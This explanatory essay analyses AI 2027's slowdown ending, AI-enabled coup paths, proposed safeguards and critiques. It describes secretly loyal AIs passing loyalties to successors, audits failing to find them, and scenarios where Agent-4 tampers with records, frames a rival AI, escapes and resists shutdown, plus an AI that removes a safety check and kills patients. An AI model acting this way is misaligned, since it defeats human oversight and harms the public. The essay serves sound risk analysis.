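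Similar events follow in other countries, and geopolitical conflicts fade or end in America's favour. Countries join a world government that leaves many powers to its members. It uses the United Nations name, but the United States obviously controls it. If the committee still controls the AIs, its influence now extends far beyond the United States, whose voters had at least a remote chance of restraining it.

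### "So who rules the future?"

An appendix to AI 2027 considers whether the committee gives up its power. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the arrangement of 2028 cannot last indefinitely. The committee holds the hard power, meaning the ability to get its way by force, but mostly leaves democratic politics alone. AI has become so cheap that people should be able to use it to find out who really runs their country. They would then demand that democratic institutions take control, and the committee would have to either surrender its power or use its AIs to subvert democracy.

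The committee could begin to give up its power if some members plotted against democracy and others, who want power to be widely shared, alerted Congress or the press. Congress would probably demand control of the AIs, and some committee members might concede to avoid defending the less democratic side in public. Because Congress is a larger group, it would probably also contain more people who care about outsiders. Legislators who opposed a power grab could try to delay it until voters could respond at the next election, and control might eventually return to the public.

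Congress can limit the committee's power only if the committee is divided. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that Congress could do little if every AI in government, industry and the military opposed it. But they expect that the AIs would not serve just one side of a divided committee, which would give Congress real influence.

But this depends on whether a majority can approve a formal order, which the committee's rules leave unclear. If it can, a committee that splits ten to five still commands all the AIs. The five dissenters can tell Congress what is happening, but they cannot stop the AIs from obeying the majority. Dissenters are in a much stronger position if formal orders need everyone's agreement, or if the committee is evenly divided.

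The members could also keep their power. Some powerful people have no moral objection to ending democracy and would fight for control if they expected to win. They could purge or overrule colleagues who objected, or offer them a somewhat larger share of power. Those colleagues might then pass that power on to larger groups, so some of these bargains could lead to a fairly democratic result even if a few people kept a great deal of influence.

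Members may also want to keep power because they fear that, in a more open society, superintelligent investigators would discover anything illegal or unethical they did on their way to the top.

Finally, keeping power could be unusually easy. Safer-∞ might find a strategy with almost no risk of failure and no need for violence. It might even be able to shift public opinion so that voters always wanted what the committee wanted, and elections could continue without threatening its power. The bloodless coup in China shows the members how smoothly such a plan could go. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the members could probably make their power permanent if they chose this course.

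They consider both outcomes plausible and do not say which one happens. But they think the question was probably settled in 2028, because Safer-4 could already foresee the whole struggle. Any member who asked it about the future would have learned that the arrangement could not last, and would have had a reason to act before the others. By 2030 all the members probably know whether their hold on power is secure, even if nobody outside the committee does. The public may therefore not start to ask who rules the country until the answer is very hard to change.

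In 2028, a majority of the committee chooses a mostly fair election despite having a superintelligence available, which offers some hope. But in 2029, a tiny circle of people still controls the AIs.

The phone adviser's forbidden topics are another bad sign. In a note to the appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they would count it as subverting democracy if the committee hid its power behind a web of lies and permanently denied people access to honest superintelligent AI. The forbidden topics might include only dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. But if they include the committee itself and the restriction is meant to last, the committee has already done what the note describes.

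### What the authors think of this ending

Kokotajlo and colleagues expect most people in this ending to do very well in the long run, compared with what they could have expected in 2025. They also warn that after 2030, even more dramatic changes will probably come by 2035. Yet they label this stage "OpenBrain Committee takeover". The label is compatible with their forecast of good lives for most people because it describes who makes the decisions. A citizen in 2030 may be healthier and richer than ever before and still have no way to remove the people in charge. If those people change their minds about how to treat everyone else, the prosperity could end.

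AI 2027 says that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation, and this caveat applies to the committee's role as much as to the ending's technical optimism. It adds that many people at leading AI companies seem to be aiming for something closer to the race ending because they believe the AIs will be aligned from the start. In private conversations, most of these people did not expect to need a slowdown.

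If they turned out to be right, a small committee would still control superintelligence, and it might face fewer rules. In the story, the committee opens its logs and restricts changes to the Spec only after it votes to slow down. Without that vote, it might have kept the older Spec and its vague chain of command.

In 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues promised policy recommendations quite different from the slowdown ending. They published them in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario they describe as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would have several companies in several countries advance slowly and safely. The slowdown ending instead shuts down five companies' projects to strengthen a sixth. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that even without a single AI monopoly,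 the world could end up with an oligarchy of "a dozen CEOs and three presidents". The Oversight Committee, with up to ten executives and one President, comes close to that description.

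## How could control of AI be turned into control of a country?

An appendix to AI 2027 called "Power grabs" explains how someone who controlled OpenBrain's AI might overthrow the American government, though nobody does so in the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that a person who controlled the best AIs could use them in place of the soldiers, officials and supporters that usurpers have always needed.

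The short appendix links to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for further analysis. The research organisation Forethought published that much longer report the same month. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on it, so the agreement between the two texts is not independent confirmation.

### Why coups need people today

Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups in episode 46 of AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI risk. In a military coup, officers use troops to seize power abruptly. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on his own office one at a time. His main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020.

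His account of military coups comes from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight their colleagues, so most of them back whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and a few important buildings and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, other soldiers join them and they do win. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most soldiers prefer the old government, because soldiers cannot safely ask each other which side they support.

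The same logic protects established democracies. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a general who proposed a coup would expect his officers to arrest him. Even after a successful coup, the new rulers need other people to keep the country running. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back.

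### The military route

Kokotajlo and colleagues consider a military coup the easiest kind of power grab to imagine. AI speeds up weapons research, and rivalry with China pushes the armed forces to deploy large numbers of AI-controlled drones and robots. Once these machines are stronger than the human army, it no longer matters what soldiers are willing to fight for. OpenBrain's AIs, or their direct successors, design and pilot the machines, so if those AIs are all loyal to one person, that person controls the machines.

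The final step is uncertain. Davidson doubts that the armed forces would put one general-purpose model in charge of every drone. They would probably use hundreds of specialised systems, contractors would review the designs, and security staff would be looking for Chinese sabotage. A plotter at an AI company might be unable to tell in advance whether a hidden loyalty would carry over into all these systems.

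Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with the loyalty of only 10% of the machines if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

The scenario's dates also limit this route. Some committee members are tempted to seize power in November 2027, but OpenBrain doesn't start converting car factories to make robots until February 2028. Anyone who planted a secret loyalty in the autumn of 2027 would have to keep it hidden until the armed forces had built and deployed the new robots.

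### The political route

A leader could also seize power from inside an institution by replacing his subordinates with AIs loyal to him. Where the law requires a human, he could appoint the most loyal person available and tell that person to follow the AI's instructions. A President who did this could make the whole executive branch, not just the cabinet, work for his political agenda.

Today, civil servants can delay an improper order, refuse it or tell a journalist. Governments also have legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. Davidson and colleagues expect cheap AI labour to remove this staffing limit. A leader could then watch far more citizens and enforce the law selectively against his opponents.

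AI could also give a leader better political advice than any human could. It could help him choose allies, plan campaigns and get slightly better terms in every deal. This would help him most if his rivals could not get the same advice, or if their AI seemed helpful but secretly served him. In the slowdown ending, the committee gives both major parties equal access to Safer-3, which prevents the simplest version of this advantage, where only one side gets the advice.

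It is uncertain how soon AI could give such advice. Studies in which AI came close to matching the most persuasive humans impressed Davidson. But he expects AI to become skilled at political strategy later than at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers during training. A leader might therefore have superhuman AI for programming well before he has it for campaign advice.

Kokotajlo and colleagues think this route could end in a superficial democracy, where AIs either fake the elections or manipulate public opinion so well that they don't need to. Hadshar describes a similar outcome in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In her example, Americans still vote, but party insiders choose the candidates with help from biased AIs run by technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete over who will hand out the most money, while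 a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

The political route has more recent precedent than the military one. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how AI could undermine civilian control, democracies now decline more often through leaders expanding their own powers than through classic coups. The political route can also help the military one, because a President who has already weakened the courts and Congress will find it easier to insist that military AIs obey him.

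### Ruling without supporters

Even a dictator depends on other people, because his bodyguards can turn on him, his officials can ignore him and workers can go on strike. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect loyal AIs to end this dependence, because AIs could staff his security service and run the country. He could even replace the people who helped him take power, so that "only the dictator's whims would matter".

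This should make potential accomplices cautious. A general who helps install such a ruler cannot count on a reward, because the ruler will soon no longer need generals. But his reluctance protects the public only while a plotter still needs generals. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on AI systems that companies use internally, similarly argues that traditional coups need many conspirators, while a small group with highly advanced AI might need hardly any.

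Davidson and colleagues estimate that the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion AI workers by 2030. The company might by then have enough computing power for about 10²³ operations per second, while estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The calculation assumes that AI would use computing power as efficiently as the brain does. Even one million workers who never sleep could do much of the work of a government.

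### Open authority and secret loyalty

Both routes assume that the AIs already obey one person. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe two ways this could happen.

In the open version, someone uses a formal position to claim the top of the chain of command. The President, for example, could argue that military AIs must obey him because he is commander-in-chief. If developers trained the AIs mainly to follow orders and only half-heartedly to follow the law, the AIs might carry out any order that was not flagrantly illegal.

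A robot army that obeyed only the President might be lawful. Davidson thinks it would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, which limits presidential control of the military. But the framers did not foresee robot soldiers, and he is not confident that the text forbids such an army. The President would not need to hide it, so the main obstacle would be political. Congress, the courts and the press could all see it and object.

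In the secret version, the AIs appear to serve their users or the government while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think leaders of AI projects are the most likely to arrange this. A company's chief executive has no public claim to command the army, so he would have to hide the AIs' loyalty to him. The main obstacle would be technical, because the loyalty would have to stay hidden for years from employees, customers and outside testers, any of whom might find better ways to detect it. Davidson thinks this would be very hard with current AI.

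A chief executive whom the Spec openly puts in charge could order the AIs to make their successors secretly loyal to him. Each generation could then do the same to the next, until the company's AIs are working in government and the armed forces. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this to a boss who changes the hiring process to select loyalists, except that the AIs could be more loyal than any human.

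The crucial order may therefore be given years before any army inspects the product. Davidson and colleagues warn that even a military buyer's careful checks could come too late, because the AIs that designed the product might already be compromised. The Oversight Committee's rule against unapproved changes to future AIs' goals addresses this danger at the right stage, while the work is still inside the company.

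### What the Forethought report adds

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors. Two of them, AIs openly loyal to one leader and AIs with secret loyalties, match the two kinds of control in AI 2027's appendix. The third is exclusive access, which means a few people can use AI far more capable than anyone else's. The appendix mentions this advantage only briefly, when it discusses political advice.

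They expect fewer people to have access to the best models. Rising costs could drive out smaller developers, and a company that automates its research could pull far ahead of its rivals. Governments might merge projects for security. Inside the leading project, AIs could replace the researchers who now use these models, while executives keep their own access.

Each risk factor makes the others worse. A head of state with exclusive access could ask for advice on how to get loyal AIs into the army. Secretly loyal AIs could do their best work only for the person they serve, which would give that person exclusive access in practice. Davidson thinks that open loyalty in the armed forces could be enough for a coup. He is much less sure that exclusive access alone would be enough, since a coup might then require a superintelligence to invent powerful new weapons quickly.

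The report also describes more paths to a coup than the appendix does, and it suggests rules to block each one.

| Path | What happens | Rule meant to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Military AIs openly obey one leader, who orders a coup | No single person may command enough military AIs to stage a coup |
| Secret loyalty | Military AIs obey someone outside the chain of command | Armed forces use AI from several independent developers, and AIs refuse to help insert secret loyalties |
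| Hacking | Someone with far better cyber capabilities disables some military AIs and seizes others | Defenders get to use powerful cyber AI first, to secure critical systems |
| Secret build-up | Someone with a huge AI workforce builds a private robot force | Several government bodies oversee weapons development |
| Conventional coup or gradual removal of checks | AI gives a leader better strategy, more surveillance and more loyal staff | Government AI may not serve partisan interests |

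In the report's example of a secret build-up, a company's AIs automate its factories and earn it trillions of dollars. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders his robots to make an army of tiny drones. A secret build-up is the only military path that works even if the armed forces never deploy autonomous weapons. It is also one of the more speculative paths, because a government would have to let a private company build a vast robot industry without supervising what it could produce.

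Two posts from 2026 argue that part of the report has already come true. Both respond to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic at first released only to selected organisations. *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats Mythos mainly as an example of exclusive access. *the coup that arrived early*, on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that the report now reads like a description of the present.

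Mythos shows that a company may have good reasons to keep a powerful model from the public. But withholding a model is only one step towards a coup. The hacking path also requires enough autonomous weapons that a hacker who controlled them could defeat the rest of the army.

### Four premises

The argument depends on four premises, though some routes to power need only some of them.

**Developers can align AIs to a particular person.** Misalignment prevents a coup only if the plotter knows about it. A sensible plotter will not give an army to AIs that are obviously misaligned. But he may go ahead if they only seem aligned, and Davidson thinks his coup could succeed before the AIs take power from him.

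AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that making a secretly loyal AI should frighten the plotter, because an AI that can hide its loyalty to him from everyone else might also be hiding its own goals from him. Even a 5% chance of this might deter a chief executive who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that a company could have good evidence from its own tests that its AI was safe, and might already be planning to sell it widely. But he accepted that a plotter would need to get the AI into the armed forces faster than competitors, and that a company worried about misalignment would hesitate to do this.

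**A company coup would be much easier if one project were far ahead.** If several companies have equally good AI, they can check each other's models for secret loyalties, and armed forces can combine their products. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a robot while another company's AI could switch it off. Having several suppliers would do less to stop a President who openly persuaded all of them to make their military AIs obey him. Davidson and colleagues therefore think that a serious risk remains even with several leading companies.

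**AIs hold military and administrative jobs.** If humans keep the military jobs, a plotter still has to win over soldiers, and the secret build-up is the only new military path left. If humans also keep the government jobs, officials can still refuse improper orders. A leader could still get superhuman political advice, but people would have to carry out his plans.

**Existing checks are too weak to stop the plot.** Congress, the courts and independent auditors can challenge an open claim to personal control if they have good information and capable AIs of their own, and if humans still do most of the fighting. A secret loyalty would be harder to stop because they would first have to discover it. Hadshar doubts that current checks would be enough, because they developed over centuries to restrain people working at human speed.

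An open coup by a head of state is therefore the kind that depends least on unusual technical conditions. It needs obedient military AIs and weak political opposition, but not a single leading company or a loyalty that nobody can detect.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10%, but called the number "very made up". He reasoned that a coup might require two uncertain steps, each with a chance of about 40%, which multiply to 16%. He also wondered whether to add the chances of the presidential and company routes, which would raise the total. The estimate is too rough to compare precisely with other dangers.

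### Would armed forces adopt AI too slowly?

Military purchasing is slow. Established suppliers protect their contracts, and officers may distrust technology they do not understand. Hadshar agrees in her interview with 80,000 Hours, but notes that the Manhattan Project took only about four or five years because its leaders thought they were racing the Nazis. She also fears that slow adoption could end in a sudden rush. If a crisis came, an army that had bought little AI would have little practice in checking it.

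*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will want to replace human operators because AI is faster and potentially cheaper. In civilian government, more than 60% of US federal employees already use AI daily, according to *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on protecting AI systems from tampering. But an official who uses AI to draft a memo can still refuse an order, so this figure is weak evidence of how soon AIs will replace officials or soldiers.

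Slow military adoption of AI is a stronger objection to AI 2027's timetable than to the general argument that control of AI could be turned into control of a country. A secret loyalty could remain hidden in an AI until the army was ready to deploy it, but each extra year would give investigators more time to find the loyalty and Congress more time to decide whom military AIs should obey.

### Would people and institutions resist?

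People's refusal to obey orders has been an important check on power. The arms control paper argues that human control of nuclear weapons was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and it asks whether military AI could allow the same kind of disobedience. If it could not, a coup would become easier.

The public might oppose such weapons before anyone could misuse them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that people do not reject military AI in general but are most uneasy about lethal force without human oversight. Opposition would therefore be strongest to the weapons most useful for a coup. But respondents who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support military AI, which the researchers had not expected. People who fear AI may therefore not oppose an AI-controlled army, especially if they believe a rival country is building one.

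Nearly everyone would lose from a coup, including most politicians, billionaires and executives. 80,000 Hours' interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, asked why these people would not stop it. Hadshar's two main reasons were that events could move too fast for institutions to respond, and that powerful people with better AI could confuse everyone else about what was happening. She added that some companies and countries already seek dominance in AI, even though a race is dangerous for all of them.

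Her reply works better for a secret loyalty or a gradual loss of democracy than for an open military takeover. Voters might not notice that a party's AI was biased, but Congress would notice if the President demanded personal control of a robot army. An open coup is therefore easiest to resist in its early stages, and the resistance has to come before the robots are stronger than the coup's opponents.

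Strong democratic institutions might also survive the change. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains democratic, while many other oil-rich states are not democracies. One explanation is that Norway's institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived. Hadshar worries that the difference could instead be the share of government revenue that comes from oil. By her rough figures, that share is about 30% in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If AI eventually provides nearly all of a government's revenue, Norway's experience may not be a good guide.

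### Train AIs to follow the law

Kokotajlo and colleagues stress that a power grab is far from inevitable, because developers could very likely make AIs loyal to the law instead of to a person. Such AIs would refuse illegal orders, as conscientious soldiers and officials do now. Testers could put military AIs through many simulated coups before deployment to check that they refuse to help.

The main difficulty is deciding what the law requires when political leaders disagree. Davidson and colleagues consider three possibilities:

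- The AI could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but this would give the writers too much power.
- It could follow the judgment of a court or committee, but that body could then stage a coup itself.
- It could interpret the text on its own, but someone might find a loophole that nobody had expected.

They don't settle on any of these. Their firmest recommendation is to test the rules and the AIs on as many strange and controversial cases as possible.

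Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that in an unclear crisis, military AIs could stand aside and leave the matter to human soldiers. This is sensible while the human army is still strong. Later it could be dangerous because, as in Davidson's point about the 10%, a small loyal group may face no serious opposition if most machines stand aside.

Strict obedience to the law could also prevent good changes. Filan pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson agreed this was a problem, because a country that automates its army has to decide in advance whom the army will support in such a conflict.

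At least one developer, Anthropic, has instructed its models not to assist in power grabs. Its constitution for Claude directs the models to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself" (quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*). Anthropic wrote the document for its mainline models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi adds that the document does not specify who may change it or who must approve a change. If Anthropic's leaders can rewrite the rule, it is a much weaker constraint on them.

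### Audit AIs for hidden loyalties

An audit could find a secret loyalty in an AI before it reaches the government or the army. Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to examine the model, its training data and the code that produced it. They also want different human teams to control different stages of development, so that no single executive can tamper with the whole process.

The main doubt is whether auditors can keep up with the company they are checking. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors without access to a model's inner workings rarely detected planted loyalties, while checks of the training data reliably identified suspicious material. Auditors therefore need access to that data, which a company's leaders may be unwilling to give. If one company has by far the best AI, the only tools good enough to check its models may be its own,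 which could share the same loyalty.

### Share access and divide control

If many people can use the best AI for political strategy, nobody gets a decisive advantage from it. Opponents can use their own AIs to work out what a leader is planning and how to stop him. Davidson and colleagues propose making most such capabilities public, or at least sharing them with all major parties, auditors and other trusted groups.

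But some capabilities are dangerous to share widely, because an AI that can design weapons or break into computers could help terrorists and hostile states. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose giving cyber capabilities to defenders first and having several government bodies supervise weapons research. Equal access to a model may also leave power unequal, since someone with more computing power can run more copies.

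Governments have long split their armed forces so that no single commander can seize power, and dividing control of military AI could help for a similar reason. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that this works for AI only if no single group can disable every means of recovery. Five weapons suppliers would offer little protection if they all relied on the same company's AI.

This advice conflicts with one possible response to misalignment, which is to create a single national project. Such a project could reduce the pressure to race and better protect its models from theft, but it would put the AI under fewer people's control. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain merges with its American rivals. The merger gives it the computing power to regain its lead over China but removes the competitors that could have checked its AIs for secret loyalties.

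### Monitor how people use AI

Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that people should use especially powerful capabilities only while many others, assisted by their own AIs, monitor that use. The Oversight Committee's shared logs are an example, and they might deter a plotter from even asking an AI for help.

Monitoring is less effective when a request looks innocent. Davidson and colleagues note that lobbying is usually legal, and that a security researcher may need to look for the same software weaknesses as an attacker. They would allow such work but later review it for patterns across many sessions, comparing these with each person's duties. The reviewers would still need help from independent AIs and enough authority to act on what they found.

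Davidson and colleagues accept that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but they still expect the safeguards to help, because many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Some safeguards would also be hard for a leader to remove alone. For example, a government could not change its contract with an AI company without the company's agreement. But a President with enough leverage to shut down five companies' leading projects, as in AI 2027, could probably also get the contract terms he wanted.

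## Is the slowdown ending plausible, and is it a good outcome?

For the committee to control a superintelligence, Agent-4 has to let people shut it down, OpenBrain has to recover from using a weaker AI while China advances, and politicians have to cooperate through an election year. Max Harms, who researches how to make AI accept human correction, thinks this is far too much to expect. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as his personal view, he calls the slowdown ending an exercise in hope that contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He considers the race ending the only realistic one of the two.

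Harms agrees with most of the forecast. He recommends AI 2027, and in the timeline he considers most likely, humans lose control of the Earth in 2028, only months later than in the story.

### Would Agent-4 go quietly?

In AI 2027, Agent-4 never tries to escape from OpenBrain's data centres, and Kokotajlo and colleagues ask why it would. Harms answers that the risk of a shutdown gives it a reason, because Agent-4 would have read AI 2027 and would foresee that the committee might vote against it. He expects it to take control of the machines it runs on, copy itself elsewhere and arrange for something to happen if anyone turned it off. It might also campaign to be treated as a person. Countries such as India, Russia and Saudi Arabia might host it in exchange for help with their economies and foreign policy.

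In the critique *AI-2027 Response*, Gatlen is also not fully convinced that OpenBrain could monitor and shut down an AI as capable as Agent-4.

Kokotajlo has since conceded much of this, though not in reply to Harms. In a comment on a later AI Futures Project scenario, he admits it is a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". He thinks Agent-4 would probably find some way to resist, perhaps by escaping.

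An escape would also change who holds power. The committee would no longer control the only very capable AI outside China, and any government that hosted Agent-4 would have a reason to defy the committee.

### Would people cooperate?

Harms thinks people's prior beliefs heavily influence whether they worry about misalignment. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping are used to leading people, so he expects them to ask for better oversight of the AI even though it may need a fundamentally different design. He is less sure about leaders with an engineering background, such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman. In his own forecast, the warning signs stay ambiguous and the people in charge learn to ignore them.

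A slowdown is also risky for whoever tries it. Harms expects that if America or China went back to a weaker model, the other would overtake it, and that if both paused, people who wanted faster progress would take the models to other countries. He thinks only a worldwide moratorium is likely to work, but that it would be extremely hard to achieve.

Harms also has a technical doubt about the slowdown ending. He approves of OpenBrain keeping the AI's reasoning readable and not training that reasoning directly. But OpenBrain still selects strongly for AIs that seem safe, which can favour those that are good at seeming safe. In a version of this mistake that researchers call "the most forbidden technique", developers train an AI against the signs they use to catch bad behaviour, and the AI may learn to hide those signs. The researchers who could not tell whether Agent-3 had become more honest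 or better at lying would face the same problem with Safer-1.

Harms's objection to the election matters most for the concentration of power. He finds the lack of partisanship before the 2028 vote far too hopeful. If AI is going well and the government is closely involved, he expects Trump to seek a third term. Harms thinks this would either cause a political split that ended the cooperation or lead Trump to have the AIs do what was needed to get him re-elected. In AI 2027, the Vice President runs instead, and the committee gives both parties the same AI advice. That decision is the story's best evidence that the committee can restrain itself. If Harms is right, the slowdown could succeed technically and still produce a President who used superintelligence to stay in office.

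He calls the creation of an oversight committee plausible, along with partial nationalisation through defence contracts, although he expects employees' loyalty to their own companies to get in the way. But he doubts whether the committee's members could keep control of the AI and use it as mildly as they do in the story.

### Would one company be so far ahead?

In the scenario's July 2027, OpenBrain's American rivals are about six months behind. Harms calls it "very wrong" to assume that one company leads its competitors by three months or more. Researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish results, and spies carry secrets between companies. OpenAI once had a clear lead and lost it. Harms also expects less secrecy than AI 2027 does, because companies need to release models to attract staff and investors, and people love to talk about their successes.

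Gatlen adds that politics is an obstacle, because Google, Meta and Musk's xAI have so much influence that a government would hesitate to anger them by favouring one company or combining their staff and computing power.

Alexander had already answered the general criticism in a passage that Gatlen quotes. He argues that the leader in most industries is only a few months ahead, but AI research will speed up so much that a small lead in time becomes a large gap in ability.

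Gatlen thinks AI 2027 applies this argument inconsistently, since DeepCent stays close to OpenBrain while Anthropic and Google DeepMind drop out of the story. The plot partly explains the difference, because DeepCent has a stolen copy of Agent-2 and the support of the Chinese government, which has concentrated the country's AI work around it. The American rivals have neither advantage, but they can hire OpenBrain's researchers and study its released models, which should also keep them closer than AI 2027 depicts. Gatlen accepts that one American company could still pull ahead if its profits and abilities compounded fast enough, or if the US government consolidated the research.

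### Two rivals, one month behind

The AI Futures Project explored this criticism in its 2026 scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*. The main author wrote it during a research training programme, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were heavily involved in choosing the events. The two main changes from AI 2027 are that OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and that Agent-4 resists being shut down. The scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, that the US government is more competent and that AIs are more persuasive.

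Competition first makes the technology more public. The companies need money, so in the spring of 2027 they release agents that can do much of the work of software engineers and other remote workers. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's AI to update the software that dispenses medicines. The AI removes a safety check to make the software faster, although it has identified the risk of overdoses, and four intensive-care patients die. After protests in several states, Congress requires AI companies to give the Department of Energy their leading models for national security tests and provides $1.5 billion for safety research. In AI 2027, Congress has no comparable access to leading models when the Agent-4 memo leaks.

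The author concludes that releasing powerful models probably reduces both the concentration of power and the loss of human control, because people find out what AI can do and watch the companies more closely. One reader replied that the public would forget four hospital deaths within days, and guessed that it would take about 10,000 deaths to cause a lasting shift in public attitudes. The number is arbitrary, but the objection is reasonable because much of the government's later competence in the scenario depends on this early shock.

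Having more than one leading company also means that an equally advanced AI from another developer can test Agent-4. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's AI, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3, which is mostly aligned, grows confident that Agent-4 is not. Agent-4 tampers with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human experts find the results ambiguous. They still judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President orders its shutdown.

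By then Agent-4 has secretly helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. The copy joins forces with China's leading AI, escapes to computers around the world and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen accept, and China overtakes the United States.

The American government responds by ending the competition. Elaris has already absorbed NeuroMorph, and in November the President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. The White House then creates an Oversight Committee of government employees and company leaders. It later offers America's closest allies votes on a few major decisions, while American members keep control of most everyday decisions.

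| | Slowdown ending | Scenario with rival AIs |
|---|---|---|
| American rivals in mid-2027 | About six months behind | One month behind |
| What happens to Agent-4 | OpenBrain shuts it down | It escapes, and other governments run it |
| Company that gains the computing power | OpenBrain | Elaris Labs |
| Who controls the leading AI | A committee of executives and officials | A similar committee, with limited votes for close allies |
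| Share of space that goes to misaligned AIs | A minority | Three-quarters |

The last row reflects the deal that ends the crisis. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner have enough weapons to do terrible damage, so Elara-3 lets them have 75% of space in return for leaving Earth alone. Elara-3 later helps overthrow authoritarian governments and establish a world government led by the United States.

The author was surprised that his story ended up so close to the slowdown ending. He had tried one version without Consensus-1, the treaty-enforcing AI from AI 2027, and another in which it served the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, and he wondered if he had lacked imagination. Kokotajlo found the story a little too fast and too optimistic, though he said such events happen quite often in the team's wargames. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a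 third world war might have broken out.

This is weak evidence that power would end up with a committee whatever the market looked like, since the same team chose the events and reused parts of the earlier plot. But it does answer the critics on one point, because close rivals limit a company's power only while they stay independent, and an emergency gives the government a reason to merge them, whichever company is ahead.

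### The fight over Fable

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government fought over the release of Fable, a powerful AI model. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstructed the dispute for *Fortune* in *The week that changed AI*, using interviews with more than half a dozen people involved.

Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of its Mythos class were too good at hacking to release to the public. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around the safeguards that gave users information useful for a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

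The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. A source familiar with the company said nobody in government had warned it that Fable might be a national security threat. The Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline, then imposed export controls that banned foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic took this as an effective ban and withdrew them. *Fortune* described it as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

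More than 100 cybersecurity experts demanded a reversal while the company negotiated with officials, according to *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a national security review. Users began regaining access on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

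In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander lists "something like the fight over Fable" among AI 2027's successful predictions. As support, he quotes his April 2025 post about what he had learned from working on the scenario. He expected people to be frightened by AI's use in hacking before its use in biological weapons, and he expected this fear to put intense pressure on governments to step in. He thought governments would not fully nationalise AI companies but would treat them somewhat like uranium miners.

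The passage fits the events of June well, but it is too general to count as a prediction of that dispute. The episode also supports AI 2027's premise that the executive branch can act against an AI company much faster than Congress can, since officials got two of the world's most capable models withdrawn in about a day.

The dispute differed from the story in other ways. OpenBrain and the White House are partners, and the President protects the company from regulation. Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms because of a fight over the company's Pentagon contract. A President who distrusts the leading company might force it to cooperate, or might give its resources to a rival, much as the scenario's President gives the resources of rival AI companies to OpenBrain. AI 2027 barely explores this possibility, although the White House briefly considers replacing OpenBrain's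 chief executive.

The argument over Fable also took place in public, and it ended in less than three weeks when the restrictions were lifted. It began because another company could test a model that Anthropic had released. Nobody outside OpenBrain and the government could have tested Agent-2 this way. The export controls restricted who could use the models, whereas the Oversight Committee decides what OpenBrain may build.

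### How close is the story to December 2026?

The critics were right about competition. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's newest model third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Three American companies were close to the front shortly before the month when OpenBrain, in the story, decides to keep Agent-2 to itself. This does not disprove Alexander's reply, since he expects small leads to become decisive only when AI speeds up research much more than it does now. The rankings also cover only models that outsiders can test, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones.

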